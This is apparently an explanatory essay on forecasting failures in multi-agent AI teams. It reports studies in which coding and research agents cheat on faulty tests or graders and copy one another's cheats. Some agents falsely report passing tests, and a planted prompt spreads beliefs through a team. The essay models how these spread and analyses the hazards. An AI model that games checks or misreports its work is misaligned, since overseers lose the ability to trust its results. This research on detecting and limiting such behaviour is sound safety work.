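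5. How are results joined? The scaffold tests each change separately. If several teams work at once, two changes may each pass alone but break the program together. Suppose this happens with 1 percent of pairs (illustrative). Five simultaneous repairs form 10 pairs and have about a 10 percent chance of at least one conflict. Ten repairs form 45 pairs and have a 36 percent chance.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes how a parent agent that combines the work of sub-agents cannot detect conflicts that are hidden from it. The paper argues that the number of agents matters much less than where in the process a team catches its errors.

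### What records of failures show

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the best-known catalogue of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They examined seven frameworks for building teams of agents, and six experts read records of runs. Their taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. The collection grew to 1,642 records, and a language model labelled most of them. In a validation test, its labels matched the experts' with 94 percent accuracy. The agents in these records ran on models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the figures for how common each type is are probably out of date, even if the types are not.

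*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports that the failures in this taxonomy fit "almost perfectly" into the universal problems of organizing. It argues that people and software face the same problems, although the best solutions may differ. The fit supports using the problems as a checklist, but it is weaker evidence that they predict anything, because almost any team failure can count as a failure to divide work, allocate it or share information.

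Predicting a team's failure from its design is a harder test. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined teams that estimated the probabilities of events. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a team whose members criticized one another, a correct minority view disappeared. The paper concludes that predicting the likely type of failure from a team's specification appears feasible, but its evidence is a few case studies.

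Larger comparisons also suggest that a team's structure affects where it fails. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in hand-designed teams were concentrated in the early steps, when a central agent planned the task and chose who would do it, while failures in an automatically generated team were spread throughout the run. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested a hierarchy for agents that act in a physical or simulated world. Workers' mistakes in carrying out tasks made up 51 to 65 percent of failures in the comparison teams but only 13 to 21 percent under the hierarchy, where a larger share came from allocating and adapting tasks. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't measure how many failures there were. For the bug-repair team, these results suggest checking the plan before adding a second reviewer.

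An agent with access to advice may not use it. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could consult a stronger model while repairing software. The agents often ignored advice if they didn't control when they received it. Agents may likewise ignore a reviewer that comments on every change.

Catalogues of failures that leave out successful runs can also mislead, because a behavior that looks like an important cause of failure may also be common in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to both. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71 percent of failed runs and 59 percent of successful ones, while incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. If we assume for illustration that half of all runs fail, a run with repeated steps has a 55 percent chance of being a failure, and a run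 with incorrect verification has an 82 percent chance.

A small sample of failed runs can be enough to find the common problems in a team of agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories and 26 specific types. A sample of 50 runs contained every broad category and about 81 percent of the specific types, but finding 99 percent of the types took 2,000 runs. An agent's refusal to revise its position was among the rarest types.

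### Does a hierarchy help?

Kim and colleagues used their 260 configurations to compare a single agent with four kinds of team. Members of an independent team work alone, and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with direct messages between workers. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

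The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where several agents could research different sources at once, centralized teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8 percent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the average score from 0.568 to 0.170, a loss of 70.0 percent. A single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, but only the third had useful work to do.

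On software repair, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 2 to 15 percent on average. Each configuration was tested on only 20 bugs, so the ranking of the team types is uncertain. Still, the company with the bug-repair team has good reason to try the coder alone before paying for a planner and a reviewer.

In this work, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors estimate, from the text of run records, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't measure how often the teams failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. The lower factor for centralized teams still suggests that a central check stops many errors from causing further work.

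*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about central control. It describes an experiment with 25,000 tasks, although its table adds up to about 20,810. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked in parallel. In the sequential design, agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided not to take part. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential design scored 0.875 for quality, 14 percent higher than the centralized design's 0.767. Two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, showed gains of about 12 percent.

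But the winning sequential design was only partly self-organized, because the researcher fixed the agents' order. In a pilot with a smaller model, teams whose agents made all their choices simultaneously did worst, scoring 0.503, compared with 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.724 for the sequential design. Agents in these fully autonomous teams often duplicated one another's roles because they could not see what the others were doing.

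In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (September 2026), Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand isolated one feature of hierarchy, a manager's power to send work back. Two teams with the same five roles, prompts, tools and models wrote reports on 43 laptops. The manager could order up to two revisions per report in the hierarchical team but could only comment in the flat team. A panel of language models rated the flat team's reports as more useful and more clearly written, and the hierarchical team used 51.5 percent more tokens.

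The revisions seem to have caused the difference. Before any revision, the hierarchical team's drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports on measures such as hedging and vocabulary. Its final reports contained 53 percent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". Clarity was 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale for each revision the manager ordered, but the manager may have ordered more revisions for harder reports, which could explain part of that relationship. The overall differences were small, at about a tenth of a point.

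Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when the manager can verify the work. Their experiment provides little support for this half of the conclusion, because no measure of quality improved when the manager had authority. A program could check only the laptops' specifications, and both teams got nearly all of those right.

### Why the experiments disagree

"Hierarchy" meant something different in each experiment. Dochkina's coordinator assigned roles before any work began, and its workers could not see one another's results. The sequential agents chose their own roles but also had much more information, so their advantage may come from seeing finished work rather than from choosing roles. An experiment could separate the two effects by assigning roles to agents that work in sequence.

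The tasks also differed, because financial research splits easily into parts and crafting an item does not. A manager agent reviewing a laptop report has no tests to check it against, so it may send back a good draft and get a worse one. A single agent correcting its own work has the same problem when it spoils more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones. In the bug-repair team, objections backed by a failing test should therefore improve the code more than objections to its style.

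More capable models may also need less structure. In a further test by Dochkina, letting eight agents choose their roles freely raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5 percent but lowered GLM-5's by 9.6 percent. Newer models now outperform all those in these experiments, so a company would have to repeat the comparison with the models it uses.

Finally, the percentages measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted successes on tasks, while the other two experiments relied mainly on the judgments of language models. Dochkina's quality scale starts at 0.25, and measuring from there raises the sequential design's advantage from 14 to 21 percent. Rankings are safer to compare than percentages. Kim and colleagues' statistical model was also better at picking the best structure than at predicting scores.

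### Delegating to copies of a model

In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when someone (the principal) delegates work to someone else (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a homeowner cannot see whether a builder has put insulation inside a wall. Suppose the builder saves $100 by leaving it out but loses $1,000 if an inspector notices. Leaving it out pays on average only if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent, so even occasional inspections can deter the builder from doing so.

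Bendor and Hammond describe how a president's subordinates can benefit from knowing more than the president does. They can influence which problems and advice reach the president and how the decision is carried out. A planner that summarizes bug reports and a coder that describes its own changes have similar opportunities. It is unclear how much of the rest of the analogy holds for software.

Penalties work differently, because a coder has no salary or career to protect. In the experiment on laptop reports, workers faced no penalty for ignoring the manager, so any obedience came from the way language models respond to instructions. Inspecting a coder's work will catch faults but may not deter them. As an illustration, if the coder cuts corners in 6 percent of its changes, perfect inspection of half the changes still lets 3 percent through, and getting below 1 percent requires inspecting more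 than 83 percent of them. Telling the coder about the inspections might change its behavior, as any text in a prompt can, but one has to measure that effect rather than calculate it from a penalty. If inspection results feed into training, later versions may become more careful or simply better at passing inspections.

Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Bendor and Hammond give the example of the US Navy's Polaris missile programme, in which several teams developed the same component independently. If each of $n$ teams succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

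$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When three teams each have an even chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent only if their failures are independent. For illustration, suppose 20 percent of the coder's changes are faulty and the reviewer misses a quarter of the faulty ones. Then 5 percent of all changes are faulty and get past the reviewer. If half of the faulty changes come from blind spots that the reviewer shares, it misses all of those and a quarter of the rest, which raises the figure to 12.5 percent. A company gets some variety by hiring people from different professions, but a team of agents gets it only if someone chooses different models, tools or information for its members.

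A forecaster can return an agent to an earlier state and run it again, which is impossible with an employee. For example, the forecaster can save the coder's state just before an edit, then run it 50 times with the reviewer able to see the test files and 50 times without. If the coder edits tests more often when the reviewer cannot see them, its behavior depends on supervision. But resetting the coder does not erase the notes it wrote in the shared folder, and other agents can still pick up its habits from them.

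The analogy holds best for the gap in information. The coder has read files and error messages that the reviewer may know only from a summary. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each kept private files and records. To evaluate them, the researchers had to compare claims such as "I fetched it" with the actual state of the agent's computing environment.

The coder can make a false claim of this kind without a conflict of interest. If compaction has removed a failed test result from its context window, it may report that every test passed. Suppose, as an illustration, that 8 percent of its reports are wrong about the tests, and that this falls to 1 percent when the scaffold puts the complete test log in its prompt. Lost information would then explain most of the false reports. If the rate stayed at 8 percent with the log in the prompt, the forecaster would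 have to look for another cause, such as training that rewarded the coder for reporting success.

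## Modelling many interacting agents as a complex system

A false report from one coder does more damage if other agents build on it. Suppose the company now runs 50 copies of the bug-repair team, and every planner reads the same folder of notes on past repairs. If one coder passes the test suite by cheating and records the repair as a success, planners on other jobs may recommend the same approach. Testing a single coder would not reveal this, because it would have no such notes to copy.

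Complexity science studies systems in which many parts affect one another, so the behavior of the whole is hard to infer from any one part. A forecaster needs it when agents read one another's work or share a memory. Agents may also share more than their designers intended. OpenAI's agents did so on an unauthorized message board during the 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) takes this incident as its starting point.

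### Thresholds, cascades and correlated failures

A threshold is a point where a small change in conditions leads to a very different outcome for the group. For example, if each bad note in the shared folder led to 0.9 more on average, bad notes would die out, but if each led to 1.1, they could multiply.

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one sets off others. For example, a coder might write that a test is unreliable. A second coder reads the note, ignores the test, and writes its own note, which a third coder then believes.

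In a correlated failure, several agents fail together because they have something in common, even if they never communicate. Ten coding agents that run on the same language model might all misread the same ambiguous sentence in a specification.

Cascades and correlated failures can leave similar records, but one can tell them apart by cutting the connection between the agents and running them again. If 20 coding agents still make the same mistake without the shared folder, they probably have a common weakness. If the mistake becomes rare, it was probably spreading through the folder.

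### The simplest model of spread

Suppose six agents read each agent's work, and each reading of a cheat converts the reader with probability $q$. One cheat then produces an average of $6q$ more at first. With $d$ readers instead of six, the number is

$$R = dq.$$

Cheating tends to spread if $R$ is above 1, which with six readers means that $q$ is above one in six, or about 17 percent. If $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first cheat, is

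$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

When $q$ is 0.10, one cheat leads to an average total of 2.5 cheats. When $q$ is 0.16, just below the threshold, the average is 25. When $q$ is 0.25, the total can grow without limit in the model, although about a third of outbreaks still die out because the first few readers happen not to copy.

Wu and colleagues derive the same condition, but define $d$ as the number of times an affected agent passes its work on before it recovers or someone isolates it. Faster correction therefore lowers $R$ as much as having fewer readers does. The model also works for mixed groups. For example, suppose three of the six readers run on a language model that copies with probability 0.3, and three on one that copies with probability 0.02. Then $R$ is 3 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.96, compared with 1.8 if all six ran on the first model.

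Honest work can also crowd out cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, model a chain of coders in which each one reads $k$ programs that passed the tests at the previous stage. They find that

$$R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0},$$

where $\theta_1$ is the chance that a coder cheats when exactly one of its $k$ examples is a cheat, and $u_0$ is the chance that it passes honestly when none of them is. With five examples and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, $R$ is 0.63 on tasks that the coder usually solves ($u_0 = 0.8$) but 1.25 on harder ones ($u_0 = 0.4$; numbers illustrative). The same cheat can therefore die out on easy bugs and spread on hard ones. In one of their experiments on hard tasks, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, increased along the chain after the original cheating agent had left. The comments that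 justified the cheat in the code also became more persuasive.

### Overlapping neighbors and repeated exposure

The rule $R = dq$ treats every reader as new to the cheat, but in many networks an agent's neighbors are also neighbors of one another. On a triangular grid, each agent has six neighbors, and those six have only 12 further neighbors between them, compared with as many as 30 if the links were random. A cheat on the grid soon reaches many agents that have already read it, so $6q$ overstates its spread.

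Repeated exposure has the opposite effect. If a cheat stays visible for three rounds and each reading converts the reader with probability 0.1, the chance that a given reader copies it is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 percent. Six readers then produce 1.6 new cheats instead of 0.6, which raises $R$ above the threshold. This calculation assumes that an agent that has resisted a cheat once is no harder to convert the next time, which experiments suggest is wrong.

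### Cheating in small teams

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its design, sample size and main analysis registered before it began. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

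Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to the team instructions rather than to teamwork. The instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record but without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

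A teammate's example had a larger effect. 94 percent of agents cheated when the record they saw contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The last column below shows the share of agents that would cheat after seeing three accepted cheats if each led the same share of the remaining honest agents to cheat as the first did.

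| OpenAI model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Three, if each had the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | Over 99% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

For gpt-5.6-terra, the first cheat halved the share of honest agents, but the next two together reduced it by only about a quarter. Some agents or problems may have been resistant from the start. A model that assumes each exposure has the same, independent chance of making an honest agent cheat would overestimate how far cheating spreads.

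Agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid's main explanation for copying is that agents treat acceptance as permission. But even a rejected cheat shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass. For the bug-repair teams, this suggests removing rejected code from the shared folder instead of only labelling it, though Vaid did not test removal.

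The effect of a warning depended on where it appeared and whether the record already marked the cheat as accepted. When the record did not label the cheat, an honest agent's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a similar comparison, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 percent did if it was marked as accepted. An honest agent's note in the record itself made almost no difference. Two chat warnings worked better than one. Of 80 agents, 61 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

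Cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Starting each job with a fresh context might therefore prevent much of the carry-over.

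Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks also could not be solved honestly, so the 94 percent figure may not apply to ordinary bugs.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents that worked for five rounds. Each agent saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. In some networks the honest agents also posted warnings.

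On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When they warned the others, the share was 12 percent by then. Cheating reached 34 percent in random networks and 26 percent in clustered ones. A difference in this direction is expected because neighbors overlap more in clustered networks, but the experiment had little power to detect it.

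Only six of the 191 agents whose behavior could vary, about 3 percent, were neighbors of the planted cheater, so most of the 11 percent that cheated initially had not copied it. One possible reason they cheated is that they saw honest teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. Cheating therefore probably started in many places in the networks, and some of the rise to 30 percent may not have come from copying.

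Overall, 44 percent of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Some agents in the first group had several cheating neighbors, so 0.44 is not a valid estimate of $q$. If each agent in that group had exactly one, $6q$ would be 2.6, which implies rapid spread. If each had three, and the readings were independent, $q$ would be 0.18 and $6q$ only 1.05, which implies hardly any spread.

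On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though the language model and the rules were the same. A forecast based on the first problem would have been wrong.

### Differences between language models

Hu and colleagues trained small open models in a way that led them to cheat, then gave the programs those models wrote to other language models as examples. With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the Anthropic model did not. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so neither result supports a general ranking of the companies' models.

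A low cheating rate on the first attempt also does not guarantee a low rate later. When GPT-5.5 failed a task, received the error messages and tried again, it cheated in 25 percent of cases. Hu and colleagues also tested separate reviewers, which blocked most cheats but rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when told that the program had passed the tests. The reviewer in the bug-repair team always has this information, because it receives only changes that have passed.

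Ideas spread less reliably. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a prompt they had evolved to spread a belief. A belief in AI supremacy took hold in teams running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash but not in those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily. A brief warning in an agent's initial instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Vaid's warnings may have worked less well because they came after the cheat was already in the record.

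### A research swarm with a flawed grader

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to study how agents collaborate. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could use a public board, direct messages and a shared library. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library. The agents' instructions forbade cheating.

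The agents had solved 37 problems honestly within an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Its false proofs entered the library, where other agents learned the method from them. Twenty-seven minutes later, all 34 remaining problems had false solutions. Nine percent of the agents cheated without hesitation, and 5 percent cheated after first refusing. Another 24 percent objected by auditing the library, warning others or filing complaints, but nobody monitored the complaints during the run. The other 62 percent never noticed and kept working on honest proofs.

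A cheat that reached 14 of 100 agents is a modest outbreak in the spread model, but those agents used it to take every remaining problem. Each problem closed after its first accepted solution, so a few fast cheaters could use up the whole set. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the agents share as well as how many are likely to cheat.

Cutting off communication would have slowed the cheats, but the researchers point out that it would also have prevented the audits. The agents that objected could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem. Giving them that power might have limited the damage, but it could also have let a mistaken or cheating agent remove good work.

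### Conventions that no agent chose

Groups of agents can also settle on shared habits without being told to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), populations of 24 to 200 agents played a naming game. At each step, two random agents each picked a name from a list. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last few interactions, and its prompt did not mention a wider population. The populations still converged on a single name.

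Some names won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose between the names Q and M. They picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction and 48.7 percent in their second, both consistent with an even split. In their third, they picked M 56.3 percent of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were mirror images. Each match then reinforced the more popular name. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

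A convention can also have a tipping point. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the losing name and measured how many it took to change everyone else's choice. The threshold ranged from 2 percent of the population for one language model to 67 percent for another. Experiments with people had found a threshold of 25 percent, which would have been a poor estimate for either model.

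Group size also affects the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found a pair of words for which individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Above a threshold size, the outcome became practically certain. That threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words. The researchers simulated the larger groups from measured choices instead of calling the language model at every step.

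De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, managed to predict group outcomes from two measured parameters. They showed an agent how the rest of its group divided between two opinions and asked which it supported. For nearly all combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that it chose the first opinion followed

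$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\}.$$

Here $m$ is the group's balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and $h$ measures the agent's own bias.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. The agent picks the first opinion 60 percent of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 3 percent of the time when everyone else holds the second. A large group that starts with the second opinion will therefore tend to keep it, even though every member leans slightly toward the first. If $h$ is above about 0.27, for example 0.4, the group will drift to the first opinion instead.

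De Marzo and colleagues tested this boundary on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, and it correctly separated the groups that kept the opinion they were biased against from those that went back to the one they favored. In one run, adding 35 agents with a fixed opinion changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. On another pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. These are predictions of group behavior, but for very simple agents that had two options, saw everyone's current opinion and remembered nothing.

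### Failing together without contact

Agents that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same missile-defence program. They generated 48 versions using various coding agents, language models and programming languages, and ran them all on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

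Combining versions still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if failures had been independent, a typical group would have failed on fewer than one input. Although assuming independence would have correctly predicted that voting helps, it would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 100.

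Using language models from different companies may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched one third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

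The size of this excess depends on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the excess can almost disappear under a different baseline or with a different choice of models and questions. For example, if a question has one especially plausible wrong option, two unrelated models will often both choose it. For the bug-repair team, it is more useful to measure directly how often the reviewer misses the coder's faults, and whether a reviewer running on another language model misses fewer.

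### Turning "emergence" into a forecast

People often describe group effects like these as emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a surprising effect should be called emergent only if a simpler description of the system still predicts its behavior. The work on opinions meets this standard, because a single number summarizes the views of 50 agents and two measured parameters predict where that number will settle. A forecast that cheating will "emerge" among the bug-repair teams does not meet it, because the forecast would be true whether there was one cheater or fifty.

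The company could make a better forecast by planting in a copy of the shared folder a note that describes a cheat. Suppose hidden tests show that the coders cheat in 10 percent of jobs when the planner reads the note and in 2 percent when it doesn't (all numbers are illustrative). Each reading then adds about 0.08 cheats. If eight planners read each note, $R$ is about 0.64, and a single cheat should soon die out. If 20 planners read it, $R$ is about 1.6, and cheating should spread until the teams run out of new readers or someone removes the notes. The company could check these predictions by running both versions for a week in a test environment. It would need to remeasure the 0.08 whenever it changed the language model or gave the teams harder bugs.

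## Analysing hazards across agents, people and procedures

A contagion model starts with an agent that cheats, but losses can also occur when every agent, person and program does what the system's designers intended. Safety engineers look for these losses in advance by examining how the parts of a system direct and inform one another, an approach called systems hazard analysis.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

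NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to signal touchdown, so that its software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This noise was normal, but the software's requirements didn't account for it, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the case to show that a mission can end in a crash even when no component fails.

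To explain such cases, Nancy Leveson proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that an accident happens when a system's controls do not enforce a safety constraint, which is a limit on the system's behavior. The lander's engines, for example, had to keep running until it was on the ground. Controls include software and valves, but also training, management and regulation.

In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance. As Leveson (2026) recounts in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, an unexpected reaction released gas and raised the pressure. A protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. Earlier tests had shown that the reactor's catalyst would not react with the liquid used to warm it, but the catalyst's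 composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson therefore judges risk by how well a system's controls enforce its constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures.

A fault tree, by contrast, traces a loss back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose the company now wants a human engineer to approve every change to code that handles customers' records. After approval, the scaffold merges the change into the shared program that all the teams work on. A faulty change gets through only if the coder makes an error and the test suite, the reviewer and the engineer all miss it. If the chances of these four failures are 20, 10, 25 and 10 percent, and the failures are independent, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one change in 2,000 (the numbers are illustrative).

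Now suppose the company added a time limit because slow approvals had held up urgent repairs. If the engineer has not answered within 60 minutes, the scaffold merges the change anyway, and the engineer reads it afterwards. In the company's records, 24 of 200 decisions took longer than an hour. The chance that the engineer's check fails to stop a faulty change therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.208, and faulty merges roughly double, to one in 960. An analyst could add late decisions to the tree, but someone who lists only broken parts and errors has little reason to think of them, because the engineer read carefully and the scaffold followed its rule.

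Leveson and Thomas explain that calculations like the one in the tree work only if components act independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not form feedback loops. The bug-repair team does not meet these conditions. Instances of one language model may miss the same errors, and the reviewer's objections affect the coder's next attempt.

### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's view of accidents to a particular system. Analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. For the company, these could be customers losing records (L-1) and customers being unable to use the product (L-2).

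Next come hazards, states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Two hazards matter here:

- H-1: the shared program contains an unchecked change to code that handles records.
- H-2: the product keeps running with a fault that deletes records.

Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H-1 becomes "the shared program must not contain an unchecked change to code that handles records". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming broken components at this stage because doing so can hide other causes. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards.

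The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Managers set the approval rules. The engineer approves or rejects changes, the scaffold runs the agents and merges their work, and the coder edits the program. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. Each controller has a process model, its beliefs about what it controls, which can be wrong or out of date. Drawing the diagram can itself reveal a flaw. Here, no feedback path shows the engineer whether the scaffold has already merged a change.

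In the third step, the analysts look for contexts in which each command would be one of the four kinds of unsafe control action.

| Kind | Example for the engineer's decision |
|---|---|
| Missing | The engineer does not approve a sound repair while a fault is deleting records |
| Wrong | The engineer approves a change that deletes records |
| Mistimed | The engineer decides after the scaffold has merged the change |
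| Wrong duration | An approval stays in force after the coder edits the change again |

Leveson and Thomas call these four kinds provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. Analysts can still overlook a command or a context.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could still lead to a hazard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives this step a formal structure, partly because new practitioners can get stuck on it. Here is the complete row for an approval that arrives after the merge.

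| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | The engineer |
| Kind of unsafe action | Too late |
| Command | The decision to approve or reject |
| Context | The scaffold has already merged a change to code that handles records |
| Hazard and loss | H-1, which can lead to L-1 |
| Scenario with correct feedback | The engineer sees the request at once, but company rules demand a second opinion, which takes two hours |
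| Scenario with poor feedback | The request does not show the deadline and sits among routine messages |
| Scenario in which the command is delayed | The engineer rejects the change at minute 55, but the message reaches the scaffold at minute 65 |
| Scenario in which the command does not work as expected | The scaffold removes the rejected change, but another team has already built on it |
| Constraints | The scaffold must not merge such a change before approval; if it does, it must alert the engineer and keep the change out of any release |

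Removing the time limit could leave a repair for a fault that is deleting records waiting all night for a sleeping engineer, which is the missing approval in the earlier table. Because both rows lead to the same loss, the analysts can see that fixing one makes the other worse. A better design might pass the request to a second engineer after 60 minutes, or switch off the faulty feature until someone decides.

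### FRAM and ordinary variation

Even if the company makes this change and every decision arrives on time, the approvals could still get worse. In a 2012 book, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which he developed to find harm that comes from ordinary variation in daily work.

Analysts using FRAM describe a system as a set of activities, called functions, each with up to six aspects. For the function "approve a change", they might be:

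- Input: the change and the coder's explanation of it
- Output: the decision
- Precondition: the tests have passed
- Resource: the engineer's time
- Control: the approval rules
- Time: the 60-minute limit

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as a different aspect of the second, as when the coder's explanation becomes part of the engineer's input. The analysts then describe how the timing and precision of each output normally vary, and look for variations that are acceptable alone but could combine to cause harm.

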